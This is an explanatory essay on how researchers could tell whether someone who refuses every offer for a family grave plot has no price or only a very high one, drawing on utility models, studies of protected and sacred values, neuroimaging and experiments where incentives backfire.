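People's views on paying kidney donors are closer to Ana's case, because many people object to such payments on principle. Elías, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, surveyed 2,666 Americans about whether they would support legal payments if these were projected to increase the number of transplants by various amounts. About 20% would switch to supporting payments if the increase was large enough. Many others supported or opposed payments whatever the increase, and opposition was especially strong when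 the patient would pay the donor directly. The respondents were judging a policy and did not have to sell anything themselves, so the survey cannot show how many would refuse money for a kidney.

The projected gain in this survey has an advantage over money because it has a natural maximum and money does not. Once every patient who needs a kidney gets one, there are no more transplants to offer. If someone still opposes payments at that point, and a larger gain never makes payments less acceptable to them, no possible gain in transplants would change their mind.

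### Why a larger sum may be a weak test

Budgets limit the size of real offers. Andersen and colleagues could raise the stakes so far because they worked where wages were low. Their largest pot was worth roughly $400, about 200 days' wages for the players.

Even a buyer with unlimited funds would find that each extra dollar mattered less. Suppose that Ana has $50,000 and that equal percentage increases in her wealth are worth the same to her. Economists represent this with a logarithm, so that the benefit of an offer of x dollars is

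ln((50,000 + x) / 50,000).

An offer of $100,000 would triple her wealth and give a benefit of 1.1. An offer of $10 million would multiply it by 201 and give a benefit of 5.3. The second offer is 100 times as large, but its benefit is less than five times as large. If she values the plot at 8 on this scale, her price is about $149 million.

This makes a refusal of $10 million easy to misread. It may show much less than a hundred times the attachment that a refusal of $100,000 shows, because Ana may have little use for the extra money. Under the logarithmic formula, the benefit of money rises without limit, so she always has some price. If the benefit levels off instead, as in the score from the first section, she may refuse every sum because she runs out of uses for money.

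Very large offers can also be less attractive than smaller ones if people don't believe them. If Ana sees a 90% chance that a buyer offering $200,000 will pay, the offer is worth $180,000 to her on average. If she sees only a 1% chance that a buyer offering $10 million will pay, that offer is worth $100,000. She could accept the smaller offer and refuse the larger one without any change in what the plot means to her. Hess and colleagues write that incentives in hypothetical choices have to be large enough to get people to trade, but make the choice less realistic if they are too large.

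Repeated follow-up offers can also reward refusal. Suppose that Ana's price is $250,000 and a buyer offers $300,000. Selling would gain her $50,000, but refusing might bring an offer of $600,000, which would gain her $350,000. If she cares about the average gain and would keep the plot if the higher offer never came, refusing is worthwhile when she thinks the chance of that offer is above one in seven. Her refusal of $300,000 would then not show that her price is above $300,000. The same could happen with ten independent buyers if each offered more than the last.

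Some researchers avoid offers by asking people to pick their price from a list that ends with "never for any amount", or something similar. The Italian questionnaire on moral values included an answer of this kind. Such an answer lets people state an absolute refusal, which they can't do with a list of sums alone. But if the largest sum on the list is $1 million, someone who would sell for $5 million has no accurate answer and may well choose "never". Adding the answers "more than the largest sum listed" and "I don't know" would help. Even then, people who answer "never" may change their minds, as Baron and Leshner's interviews showed.

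### Offering something other than money

Suppose Ana would refuse every sum of money. She might still give up the plot for a cure for her daughter's illness, or to let a hospital build an emergency ward that would save lives. Her refusal to sell for money would then be absolute, but she would not put the plot before everything else. A record of cash offers alone cannot show whether she does.

Money is hard to separate from these other goods because it can sometimes buy them. Ana may accept $2 million for the plot if a clinic sells the cure for that amount and she has no other way to pay, but she may refuse $2 billion if no treatment exists. Her values are the same in both cases, but money can buy the cure only in the first.

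Rekola (2003), in *Lexicographic Preferences in Contingent Valuation*, analyses people who rank their wants, rather than goods, in strict order of priority. Such a person may have no price for a good if each good serves only one want, but may have one if goods serve several wants and each want can be met by several goods. Suppose Ana's first priority is to honour her parents, and she cares about money only after that. If keeping the plot is the only way to honour them, no sum will persuade her to sell it. If she could also honour them by endowing a school in their name, a large enough sum might, because the money would then serve her first priority too.

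It also matters whether Ana is giving something up or choosing between two gains. Rosenberger, Peterson and Loomis (2002), in *Applying a Method of Paired Comparisons to Measure Economic Values*, asked people to choose between goods they did not yet own and sums of money. The sum at which someone switches from the good to the money is their price for it. They used this design partly because owners tend to demand more, since they feel they are losing something. The $20,000 a stranger would take instead of a free grave plot is therefore a poor estimate of what Ana would accept for hers.

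### Choosing the range and the currency

The eleventh buyer, or a researcher working for him, could plan a test of Ana's refusal as follows.

1. Start with the sum that the prediction has to cover. The buyer is considering $10 million, so the test should reach $10 million if possible. Larger offers would matter only to someone who wanted to know whether Ana has any price at all.

2. Raise the offers by multiples. Doubling from $100,000 passes $10 million in seven steps, while adding $100,000 each time takes 99. Because extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot, small additions to a large offer are unlikely to change many answers.

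3. Remove the reward for holding out. The researcher can draw one sum at random from a fixed list, offer it once and promise that no further offer will follow. With many owners, the researcher can assign different sums to different people at random and compare how many refuse. With Ana alone, a single offer gives a single refusal or acceptance, but at least its meaning is clear.

4. Make the offer believable and check that she has considered it. For a real offer, a bank can hold the money before she answers. For a hypothetical one, the researcher can ask how likely she thinks payment would be, and can repeat a question later. In the South Yorkshire survey, 14% of respondents changed their answer to one repeated question and 5% to another, which gives some idea of how often people slip.

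5. Ask why she refused. She may distrust the buyer, object to selling graves or want more money, and her choices alone will not reveal which. Killi and colleagues warn that people may rationalise their choices afterwards, so her explanation is evidence about the cause and does not settle it.

6. Keep the plot the same and change what she would get for it. A researcher could begin with something that serves the same purpose, such as permanent care for the graves at another site, and then move to something unrelated, such as treatment for a relative. These questions should be hypothetical where a real offer would exploit someone's illness or need. If she accepts any of them, the plot does not come before everything else. If she refuses them all, the researcher should list exactly what she refused, because she may still accept something that nobody thought to offer.

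## Testing with smaller or less likely losses

A $10 million offer is expensive to make and hard to believe. A researcher can avoid both problems by keeping the payment small and reducing what Ana stands to lose. Asking for a smaller piece of the plot would not work well, because a strip of grass at the edge may contain no graves. Offering her a small chance of losing the whole plot stays closer to the original question. Suppose a buyer puts a million tickets in a drum and marks one "lose". If Ana lets him draw a ticket, he pays her $100 whichever one he draws, and he takes the plot if it is the marked one.

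### From a small risk to a large price

Let V be Ana's price, M the payment (no longer the highest offer she has refused) and q the probability that she loses the plot. Assume for now that every dollar is worth the same to her and that she maximises expected utility, which means that she multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If she refuses the draw, she keeps something worth V. If she agrees, she gets M for certain and keeps the plot with probability 1 − q. She therefore agrees when

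M + (1 − q)V ≥ V, or equivalently V ≤ M/q.

For the drum, M/q is $100 million. If Ana agrees, her price is at most $100 million, and if she refuses, her price is higher or she has none. To predict whether she would sell the plot for $10 million, the buyer would offer her $100 to accept a risk of one in 100,000. If she took it, the calculation implies that she would sell.

Such offers seem to be common in everyday life. Econlib (2006) uses them to explain why economists distrust lexicographic preferences: someone who put a long life before everything else could not take even the smallest risk to it for any joy, however great. Baron and Leshner mention that people who say they would never trade life for money are often asked whether they would cross the street to collect $1,000 they had just won. If crossing carries a one-in-ten-million risk of death, someone who does it for $1,000 values her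 life at no more than $10 billion. Similarly, if Ana declines to pay a lawyer $100 to remove a one-in-a-million risk that a clerical error will cost her the plot, she seems to value it at no more than $100 million.

Such choices are weaker evidence than an answer about the drum. Ana may not know about the clerical risk, or may think it smaller than the observer does. The choices also count as evidence only if she had a safer alternative, because someone who put survival first would still cross the street if staying at home were just as dangerous.

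### When extra money matters less

The calculation assumed that every dollar is worth the same to Ana. If she has $50,000 in the bank, the logarithmic formula used earlier gives $100 a benefit of about 0.002 and $10 million a benefit of 5.3. If she accepts $100 for a risk of one in 100,000, the plot is worth at most 0.002 × 100,000, or 200, on the same scale. That doesn't show that she would sell it for $10 million, because a plot worth 200 would have a price in dollars more than 90 digits long. To conclude that she would, we would need to see her accept $100 for a risk of about one in 2,650, which is 38 times the risk that the simple calculation requires.

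If the value of money levels off, she can accept a small risk of losing the plot and still have no price for it. Under the score from the first section, plots + d / (d + 1), where d is dollars, no sum would buy the plot. But if she has $50,000, another $100 raises her score by about 0.00000004, so she would accept $100 for any risk below about one in 25 million. If she accepted a risk near that limit, the M/q calculation would wrongly put her price at no more than about $2.5 billion.

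Baron and Leshner argue that people who will trade one thing for another when the chance of loss is low should also trade when it is high, unless the value of what they get in return has a maximum. Taking a small risk with the plot for money is evidence against the dictionary rule, which puts the plot ahead of money even when the chance of losing it is tiny. It is weaker evidence against absolute refusal, because if the value of money to a person has a maximum, they could take that risk and still refuse to give up the plot for any sum.

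### Whether every ticket counts the same

Suppose Ana lets the buyer mark one ticket for $100. If she would do the same for the second ticket, the third and so on, she would end up with a million marked tickets and $100 million, and she would have sold the plot. Inferring these later choices from the first requires the independence axiom, which says that a preference between two gambles stays the same when both are mixed with the same chance of something else. Marking one more ticket should then be equally bad for Ana however many are already marked.

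People do not always reason this way about serious harm. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes experiments in which a man can save two people by raising the risk of death for four bystanders. Participants were confident that he should raise it from 0% to 25% but should not raise it from 75% to 100%, although each change adds one expected death. They also had no significant preference between a rise from 0% to 95% and a rise from 95% to 100%, even though the first adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second only 0.2.

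If Ana treats her plot this way, she might sell the first ticket for a low price and refuse any sum for the last. But this pattern may depend on how the researchers ask the question. In another of these experiments, participants gave nearly the same answers whether saving five people meant killing one person for certain or taking a 1% chance of killing 100. They seem to have multiplied the number of deaths by the probability, as the M/q calculation requires. All of these cases are about killing strangers, and people may think differently about losing something of their own.

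The calculation also requires continuity. Suppose Ana prefers having the plot and $100 to having the plot alone, and prefers the plot alone to having only the $100. Continuity means that some chance of losing the plot would then leave her indifferent about taking the $100. If she gives the plot lexical priority over money, no such chance exists. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that people who satisfy the other standard axioms, including independence, but not continuity, act as if they had a list of utilities in order of priority. They compare two gambles by the expected value of the first utility and use the next one only to break a tie.

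Shakerinava and colleagues apply this to AI systems with a safety requirement that overrides everything else. Under their "Safety First" axiom, a gamble with any chance of the worst outcome is worse than every safe gamble. In one of their examples, an agent gives up a high reward because the route to it is more dangerous, but takes the higher reward when it starts from a place where both routes are equally dangerous. If losing the plot were Ana's worst outcome, she would refuse the drum at any price, but she would still choose the better-paid of two equally risky jobs.

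### What an absolute refusal implies about risk

"Ana would never sell" leaves open what she would do about a one-in-a-million chance of losing the plot. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that three answers a defender of lexical priority could give all fail.

Refusing all risk would rule out almost every act. Huemer's example is someone who must never break a promise. Any act might break a promise she has forgotten, so every act would be wrong. Similarly, if Ana accepted no risk to the plot, she would have to spend all her time and money making it slightly safer.

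If the rule forbids only losses that are certain to happen, it almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. It would allow Ana to sign an ordinary contract of sale, since the buyer might go bankrupt before paying. Her ten refusals would then have to mean that $100,000 was too little.

The remaining option is a threshold. Suppose Ana refuses every sum for a risk above one in 1,000 but will accept a smaller risk for enough money. Ten buyers each offer her a good price for a one-in-5,000 risk. Each offer is acceptable by itself, but together they create a risk of about one in 500. Huemer objects that if each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, it should be right to do both.

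Each answer predicts different choices. The table shows whether any sum, however large, would make Ana accept a given chance of losing the plot.

| Hypothesis | One in a million | One in 100 | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has a price and values money without limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Money levels off, and the plot is worth 50 times the most that more money could add | Yes | Yes | No |
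| She accepts no risk | No | No | No |
| She refuses only a certain loss | Yes | Yes | No |
| She refuses any risk above one in 1,000 | Yes | No | No |

If Ana accepts money for a one-in-a-million risk, that rules out only the hypothesis that she accepts no risk. Her refusal would rule out none of the hypotheses, because she might have accepted a larger sum. Accepting a one-in-100 risk would also rule out the one-in-1,000 threshold. But distinguishing a very high price from an absolute refusal that allows some risk would require offering her money for a certain or nearly certain loss, and the drum was meant to avoid such expensive offers.

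Huemer is writing about what people ought to do, and people can follow rules that he considers paradoxical. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that Ana should have a threshold, but only weak evidence that she doesn't have one.

### Replies to the problem of risk

One reply to Huemer is to add up the risks. Ana could limit her total risk to one in 1,000, so she would accept five of the ten buyers and refuse the sixth. Huemer objects that if punishing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden above some level of risk, a court system that holds millions of trials will exceed that level, however careful each jury is. A juror who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might also need stronger evidence in the next case than a new juror would.

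The objection is persuasive for courts but less so for Ana, who has one plot and could reasonably set a lifetime limit. Her choices would then be hard to interpret, because an observer who saw only the sixth refusal might conclude that she never takes risks.

Another reply is to limit the risk to each individual and ignore the total. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. Under a limit of 10% per person, the soldier would have to destroy a city, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10%. This reply also does not help with repeated risks to the same thing, which is Ana's situation.

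Some absolutists forbid only intended harm, so accidental risks do not break their rule. Huemer replies that uncertainty returns when someone intends to harm a person who may be innocent. A rule against only intended harm would forbid Ana to sell the plot but might allow her to neglect a small legal risk to it. An observer could then learn little from the accidental risks she tolerates about whether she would sell.

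Other philosophers think absolutism can survive the problem. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) uses orthodox expected utility theory to defend the view that saving a life matters more than sparing any number of people a mild headache. The theory allows this view if the value of the lesser good levels off, as the value of money does in the second row of the table. Ana would then have a threshold, but Huemer's objection would not apply, because each payment would make the next one less valuable to her. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* defends absolute moral constraints more generally, with formal results about which kinds can deal with uncertainty.

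Huemer prefers to give every reason a finite weight W and multiply it by the probability p that the reason applies, giving p × W. This is the M/q calculation in another form. He adds that it is unclear what evidence could favor an absolute rule over a finite but very large weight.

### How people with protected values respond to small risks

In Baron and Leshner's interviews, described earlier, students who thought of an exception to a "never" answer changed that answer about 23% of the time. In a later experiment, people tried to think of exceptions to some items, and the share of those items they called unacceptable whatever the benefit fell from 48% to 34%. The share hardly changed for the other items, which suggests that people weren't changing their answers just because they had been asked twice.

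Most of the exceptions in that experiment were trades of like for like, such as one species for another. Accepting such a trade does not show that someone has a price in money. If floods threatened two family graves and Ana could save only one, she would have to give up the other, even if she would never sell either.

Baron and Leshner also studied such conflicts by asking 52 people to imagine being the US president and having to cut programmes such as famine relief or the enforcement of laws against clear-cutting forests. When two protected values conflicted, people gave priority to one in 53% of cases, compared with 57% for ordinary values. In about two-thirds of the conflicts between protected values, they did not say that cutting either programme would be wrong. They were also more likely to say that such choices can always be avoided (23% compared with 12%). Some people may therefore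 call a value absolute partly because they do not expect it to conflict with another.

The experiments on risk are closer to the drum example. In Experiment 6, 49 people imagined being officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Its possible benefits included halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and its possible harms included the extinction of a wild plant. Baron and Leshner counted a value as protected when someone said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or unacceptable even then. The table shows how often people approved the wheat.

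| Chance of harm | No protected value, certain benefit | Protected value, certain benefit | Protected value, 10% chance of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 85.5% | 43.0% | 13.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72.4% | 28.2% | 7.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.6% | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 33.7% | 7.5% | 0.8% |

People with protected values approved the wheat in 43% of cases when the benefit was certain and the risk was smallest, at one in 10 million. People who accepted no risk of harm would never have approved it. Under a stricter definition, which also required people to call the risk or the act immoral, the figure was 38%, though that analysis included only 12 people. The other 57% of cases under the basic definition fit a rule against accepting any risk, but they also fit a finite value too high for the benefits offered.

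The procedure may have exaggerated the effect of risk. Participants saw the risks in increasing order on one screen, and the software prompted them to redo their answers if they rated a worse option above a better one. This check would miss careless answers that made someone look sensitive to risk while catching those that went the other way.

Baron and Leshner recognise that people may treat very small probabilities as zero. In that case, Ana might accept $100 for a one-in-a-million risk because she thought there was no risk, and still refuse to sell at any price. So in Experiment 7 they also varied the amount of harm. They asked 52 people about harms such as an extinction or the decay of an important painting, using the same four probabilities and from 1 to 125 occurrences.

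People with protected values were less willing to accept these risks, but the amount of harm affected their answers about as much as it affected answers about ordinary values. They accepted a one-in-10-million chance of a single occurrence more than half the time. These results are evidence against a rule that treats all violations alike, but they are equally consistent with a threshold for expected harm and with a finite value. The answers also depended on question order. People with protected values accepted the risks 36% of the time if they rated them before answering questions about their values, and 18% if they rated them afterwards.

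A researcher can check whether Ana ignores small probabilities by using an offer she has already refused. Her price is above $100,000, so under the simple calculation she should refuse $50 for a one-in-1,000 risk, because accepting would imply a price of at most $50,000. She should also refuse it under the logarithmic formula. If she accepts, at least one of the assumptions behind these calculations is false for her, and a researcher cannot use them to turn her answers about small risks into a price.

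### Losing a plot and selling one

Both calculations also assume that Ana cares only about having the plot and how much money she has. But she may object to the act of selling. Baron and Leshner note that people with protected values for forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would change nothing. Someone with such a rule about graves might refuse the drum however small the risk, because by agreeing she would be offering the grave for money. She might also neglect the legal risk without breaking the rule.

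Ana could break her own rule and still hold the value. Baron and Leshner treat guilt as a sign that the value is real, though they say the guilt may be unwarranted if the value does not survive reflection. For the eleventh buyer's purposes, Ana has a price if she would sell, even if she would feel guilty about it.

### Envelopes that may never be opened

In *Social preferences or sacred values?*, Chen and Schonger (2022) developed a way to detect whether people care about a decision apart from its consequences. A person writes a decision and seals it in an envelope. With a known probability, the researchers open the envelope and carry out the decision. Otherwise they shred it unread, and the outcome does not depend on what the person wrote.

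Suppose Ana writes "sell" or "keep" in reply to an offer of X dollars, and let π be the probability that someone opens the envelope holding her answer rather than shredding it. If she cares only about consequences, she should write what she would choose if she knew the envelope would be opened, because her answer makes no difference if it is shredded. Changing π therefore doesn't change her answer. Chen and Schonger prove this without the independence axiom, assuming only that people prefer a gamble that gives them a better chance of outcomes they like more.

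Someone who puts duty before everything else also gives the same answer at every π. If Ana believes that agreeing to sell a grave is always wrong, she will think it just as wrong when her agreement is in an envelope that will probably be shredded. Chen and Schonger represent such a person with a dictionary rule that puts duty first and consequences second.

People who weigh duty against consequences do change their answers. Suppose Ana would accept $250,000 for the loss of the plot itself, but writing "sell" feels wrong to her, and she would need another $50,000 to make up for that. She pays this moral cost whether or not anyone opens the envelope, but she gets the money only if someone does. Writing V for the value of the plot itself and D for the moral cost, she writes "sell" when

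π(X − V) ≥ D, or equivalently X ≥ V + D/π.

She sells for $300,000 if the envelope is certain to be opened, but she needs $750,000 if the chance is one in 10 and $50.25 million if it is one in 1,000. If a buyer tried to save money by offering $10 million with a one-in-1,000 chance of a sale, she would refuse, although she would accept $300,000 for an ordinary sale. Judging from everyday risks would instead lead him to underestimate her price, because neglecting a legal risk does not involve writing "sell", so at best it reveals V and leaves out D.

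Chen and Schonger tested the method with donations. In Zurich, participants divided 20 Swiss francs (10 in one session) between themselves and Doctors Without Borders, with either a 15-in-16 or a 3-in-16 chance that the researchers would carry out their decision. They gave an average of 25% when the chance was high and 38% when it was low. In an online version, 902 participants divided 50 cents between themselves and the Red Cross. They gave 18% when their decision was certain to be carried out and 27% when it had a 1% chance.

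We would expect this if participants had mixed motives, since being generous costs less when the decision probably won't count. But the Zurich evidence is limited. The analysis could include only the 71 of 264 participants whose envelopes the researchers opened, and the difference in average donations was significant only at the 10% level. The online sample was larger, but the researchers could see every decision, so participants may have wanted to look generous to them.

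Some donors might have given more at a low probability to make up for the chance that their gift would not count. Chen and Schonger tested this by varying what the charity received when a decision did not count. When the charity received the whole sum anyway, donors with this motive should have given less as the probability fell, but donations still rose. The desire to think well of oneself is harder to rule out as a motive, because a person remembers what she wrote even after the researchers shred it.

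Each participant saw only one probability, so the results show that some people had mixed motives but not which ones. A researcher could learn more about Ana by asking her about the same $10 million at several probabilities. If her answer changed from "sell" to "keep" as the probability fell, she would have a price and would probably be weighing duty against consequences. If she wrote "keep" every time, she might have an absolute rule against selling, or she might care only about consequences and have a price of $50 million.

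## Evidence beyond acceptance and refusal

When Ana's choices don't show whether she would refuse any price or only has a very high one, a researcher could look at other evidence, such as the reasons she gives, whether she says the same thing a year later, how angry an offer makes her, or what happens in her brain when she thinks about selling. Any of these would help if it differed between people who would refuse any price and people who would accept a very high one.

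### An auction for signatures

Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, collected several of these kinds of evidence at once. They asked 43 adults to choose one statement from each of 62 opposing pairs, on subjects ranging from Coke versus Pepsi to willingness to kill an innocent person. Participants could later sell a choice by signing a document that endorsed the opposite statement. The researchers paid for signatures because they could not ethically pay anyone to act against their values.

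For each choice, a participant could name an asking price from $1 to $100 or opt out. Two ten-sided dice then produced a number from 1 to 100, and if it was higher than the asking price, the participant sold the answer for that number of dollars. People have a reason to state their true price because the dice set the payment. Someone who asks for more than she needs gains nothing and may miss a sale she wanted.

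On average, participants put a price on 58.6% of their answers, though individual shares ranged from 8.1% to 100%. For most answers, people either asked for $1 or opted out of selling, and asking prices became less common towards $100. Berns and colleagues classed the answers that people opted out of selling as sacred values.

The stakes were lower than they look, and far lower than for someone refusing $100,000 for a grave. Participants earned the average over all their answers, sold and unsold, so selling one answer for $100 added only about $1.61 to their pay. Opting out instead of asking for $1 cost them about 80 cents on average. They may not have been thinking of these smaller amounts, since the instructions told them to value each statement between $1 and $100.

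### What opting out means

Berns and colleagues acknowledge that opting out could mean either that the value was not for sale or that the offer was too low. They add that $100 may not have been enough for some answers, but that the same could be true of any sum. They still argue that a higher limit would have made little difference, because the asking prices thinned out towards $100 and fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve with a long, shrinking tail.

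That argument works only if the unsold answers belong on the same curve. Suppose a participant would sell 36 answers for less than $100 each, few of them for close to $100, and another 26 for between $10,000 and $1 million each. She would name 36 prices and opt out 26 times. Someone with the same 36 prices who would never sell the other 26 answers would do the same. The curve describes only the answers people would sell for $100 or less, so it can't predict the prices of the rest, just as the prices of Ana's furniture couldn't predict the price of her plot.

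*The Conforming Brain and Deontological Resolve* (Pincus, LaViers and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, treats opting out as a high price. The researchers repeated the auction with 77 people after telling them how many earlier participants had agreed with each of their choices. They describe opting out as a refusal to compromise a value for money. But to measure the influence of other people's opinions, they used a Tobit model, which here assumes that every answer has a price and that researchers cannot see prices above $100. They entered each opt-out as $101 and marked the true price as higher. This is a reasonable way to estimate social influence, but it assumes that no refusal is absolute.

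Most participants in the follow-up raised their prices or opted out as the reported agreement rose. Some refusals therefore seem to have depended on what people had just learned about others, which weakens the case that opting out reveals a fixed rule.

### Reasons and stability

Between six and 14 months after the first study, 28 of the 32 people whom Berns and colleagues had scanned chose between the same statements again. They made the same choice 96.4% of the time for sacred values and less often for other values. We can therefore predict with some confidence that a person who opted out will hold the same view a year later. But the survey did not repeat the auction, so we cannot conclude that they would refuse to sell again. People may keep a preference, such as liking dogs more than cats, and still accept $1 to sign a statement that contradicts it.

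The same survey asked people whether they had made each choice by considering right and wrong, costs and benefits, or neither. They gave right and wrong as the reason for 73.2% of the sacred values and 27.8% of the answers they had priced. A moral reason is therefore useful evidence that someone will refuse $100, but it is far from conclusive. If these averages apply equally to everyone, about 35% of the answers people explained by right and wrong were ones they had priced at $100 or less.

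This question was about why people had chosen a statement, and they may have had other reasons for refusing to sell it. Someone who thinks it wrong to hurt animals might refuse to sign the opposite statement because she would be embarrassed to see her name under it. Asking Ana why she turned down the $100,000 would be more direct. If she said it was too little, she would probably have a price. "I would never sell a grave" is harder to interpret, because some people revise such answers when they try to think of exceptions, as Baron and Leshner's students did.

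### What a brain scan could add

Berns and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough measure of brain activity. Participants first read the statements one at a time without choosing between them. They did not yet know about the auction, so their brain activity could not reflect plans to sell.

Statements from pairs that people later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which earlier studies link to moral judgement, and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which they link to retrieving rules. Statements from pairs that people later priced produced more activity in parts of the parietal cortex that seem to be involved in weighing costs and benefits. The difference in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex remained when the researchers excluded statements about illegal acts. Pincus and colleagues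 found the same difference in new participants. It was larger in people who were less influenced by others' opinions, though this result was only just statistically significant.

These results support the claim that people handle some values by recalling a rule when they make decisions. But people can follow a rule and still make exceptions. A shopkeeper may refuse credit without thinking about each case, then give it to a customer who offers his house as security. Ana may likewise apply a rule against selling graves to every offer she has seen, and begin weighing costs and benefits only at $10 million. Someone else might weigh every offer carefully and refuse them all.

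Both studies compared values that people refused to sell for $100 with values they would sell. A person with a price of $50 million and a person with no price would both refuse the $100. To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare people who refused but would sell for a much larger sum with those who still would not.

Without that comparison, the eleventh buyer can only guess how much a scan should change his mind. In the earlier example, after Ana's refusals, he put the probability of absolute refusal at 40% and the probability of a price above $100,000 at 60%. Suppose that 80% of people with no price and 70% of people with a high price show strong rule-related activity. If Ana's scan shows it too, the probability of absolute refusal rises to 43%. If the two percentages are swapped, the same scan lowers it to 37%.

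The pattern of activity may also depend on the task. In *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019) scanned 30 men in Barcelona who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, an armed Islamist group, while the men rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. For sacred values, they showed less activity in several areas linked to weighing costs, including the inferior frontal gyrus, which overlaps with the area where Berns and colleagues had found more activity. Both results may be right, since reading a statement and rating a sacrifice are different tasks, but they don't give the buyer a simple sign of absolute refusal. As *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* points out, samples chosen for their extremism also limit what researchers can predict about anyone else.

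### When extra money makes a deal worse

Anger at an offer seems more promising, because in some experiments it rose when the offer improved. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports surveys of 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. All of them opposed the compromises in these deals. The researchers called participants moral absolutists if they rejected any such trade however great the benefit to their people. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees.

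The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of a deal. In one experiment, with settlers, the basic version was a peace treaty under which Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. The second version added a US payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. In the third, the Palestinians would instead give up their claim that refugees have a right to return to their former homes in Israel. This concession was symbolic, because the basic treaty already did not require Israel to take in any refugees.

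The added incentive reduced anger and support for violence among people who were not absolutists, but increased both among absolutists. The students showed the same pattern when a deal that gave up Palestinian sovereignty over East Jerusalem also offered each family $1,000 a year for ten years. A promise of peace and prosperity instead of money had a similar effect. Atran (Library of Social Science, 2018) says that research with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians has also found that material incentives can backfire.

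A simple price model cannot explain this. If Ana's price is $250,000, she will neither give the plot away nor sell it for $100,000, but the $100,000 should bring her closer to agreeing. The dictionary rule has the same problem. Under it, Ana puts keeping the plot first, but if she had to lose it, she would rather have $100,000 than nothing. The experiments are therefore evidence against both hypotheses in their plain form, and they do not favour absolute refusal over a very high price.

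Ginges and colleagues think people follow a moral rule against measuring sacred things on a material scale, and that a bigger incentive makes the measuring more obvious. They predicted the backfire on these grounds, which is some evidence for their explanation. But they also write that resisting attempts to buy off a value does not make its worth infinite. Because they measured anger and support for violence, we do not know whether a much larger incentive would have led anyone to accept.

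### Adding the cost of an insult

A price model can produce the same results if taking money has a cost of its own. Let x be the offer, V what the plot is worth to Ana and c(x) the cost to her, in dollars, of the insult in being paid x for it. If every dollar is worth the same to her, her net gain from selling is

x − V − c(x),

and she sells when this is zero or more. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, use a formula with a similar structure for people deciding whether to support an unwanted facility near their homes. Compensation appears in it once among the benefits and again in a separate term.

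The table shows Ana's net gain, in thousands of dollars, if the plot is worth $250,000 to her.

| Cost of the insult | No payment | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million | Her price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −250 | −150 | 750 | 9,750 | $250,000 |
| $150,000 for any payment | −250 | −300 | 600 | 9,600 | $400,000 |
| $1.50 per dollar offered, up to $1.5 million | −250 | −300 | −750 | 8,250 | $1.75 million |
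| $1.50 per dollar offered, without limit | −250 | −300 | −750 | −5,250 | None |

With any of the three insults, being offered $100,000 is worse for Ana than being asked to give the plot away, and by the same amount. Comparing one incentive with none, as each of these experiments did, therefore cannot distinguish the three insults. Yet she would accept $10 million with two of them and refuse every sum with the third. With the third, her refusal of money is absolute even though the plot is worth only $250,000 to her. She might still exchange it for something that did not feel like payment.

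Asking about several sums gives more information. Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, report interviews with families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers about how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. People found 100,000 dinars less acceptable than 10,000, and 1 million much less acceptable still. They approved of modest help for a family that had lost a wage earner or a home, but thought a large payment would make it look as if the bomber had acted for money. Acceptability kept falling as the sum rose, which fits an insult that grows with the sum better than a fixed insult. The interviews don't show whether the insult eventually stops growing, and these people were judging what payment was proper, not deciding whether to sell.

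If larger offers insult Ana more, her refusal of $100,000 would not show that her price is higher. She might accept $20,000 as help with moving the graves but refuse $100,000 because it looks like profit.

In other cases a larger offer could remove the insult. Tirole and Bénabou (2007), in *Identity, Dignity and Taboos*, describe people who protect their pride by turning down "insultingly low" offers. An offer can also put people off because of what it suggests. Simora, Frondel and Vance, in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, found that personal payments made Germans less willing to accept new power lines. They consider two explanations: payment may weaken people's willingness to help for its own sake, or it may make them suspect the lines are harmful. Similarly, an offer of $10 million for a grave plot might make Ana suspect that something valuable is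 in the ground, and she might then hold out for more.

Atran and Axelrod object to explaining refusals this way. An economist can always say afterwards that someone was holding out for a greater benefit, such as eternal glory, but in their view this does not help explain or predict the refusal. The objection is fair if a researcher chooses the curve c(x) after seeing the answers, since some curve will fit almost anything. It is weaker if the researcher says in advance what would remove the insult and then tests whether removing it makes people more willing to trade.

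### Removing the insult

The symbolic concessions come close to such a test. Among absolutists, they roughly halved the odds of intense anger in the student survey and cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by about three-quarters. They added no material benefit and didn't make people more confident that the deal would work. These results could mean that a gesture of respect reduces the insult, or that people follow a moral rule that allows them to exchange one sacred value for another. Less anger also doesn't mean that people would have accepted the deal.

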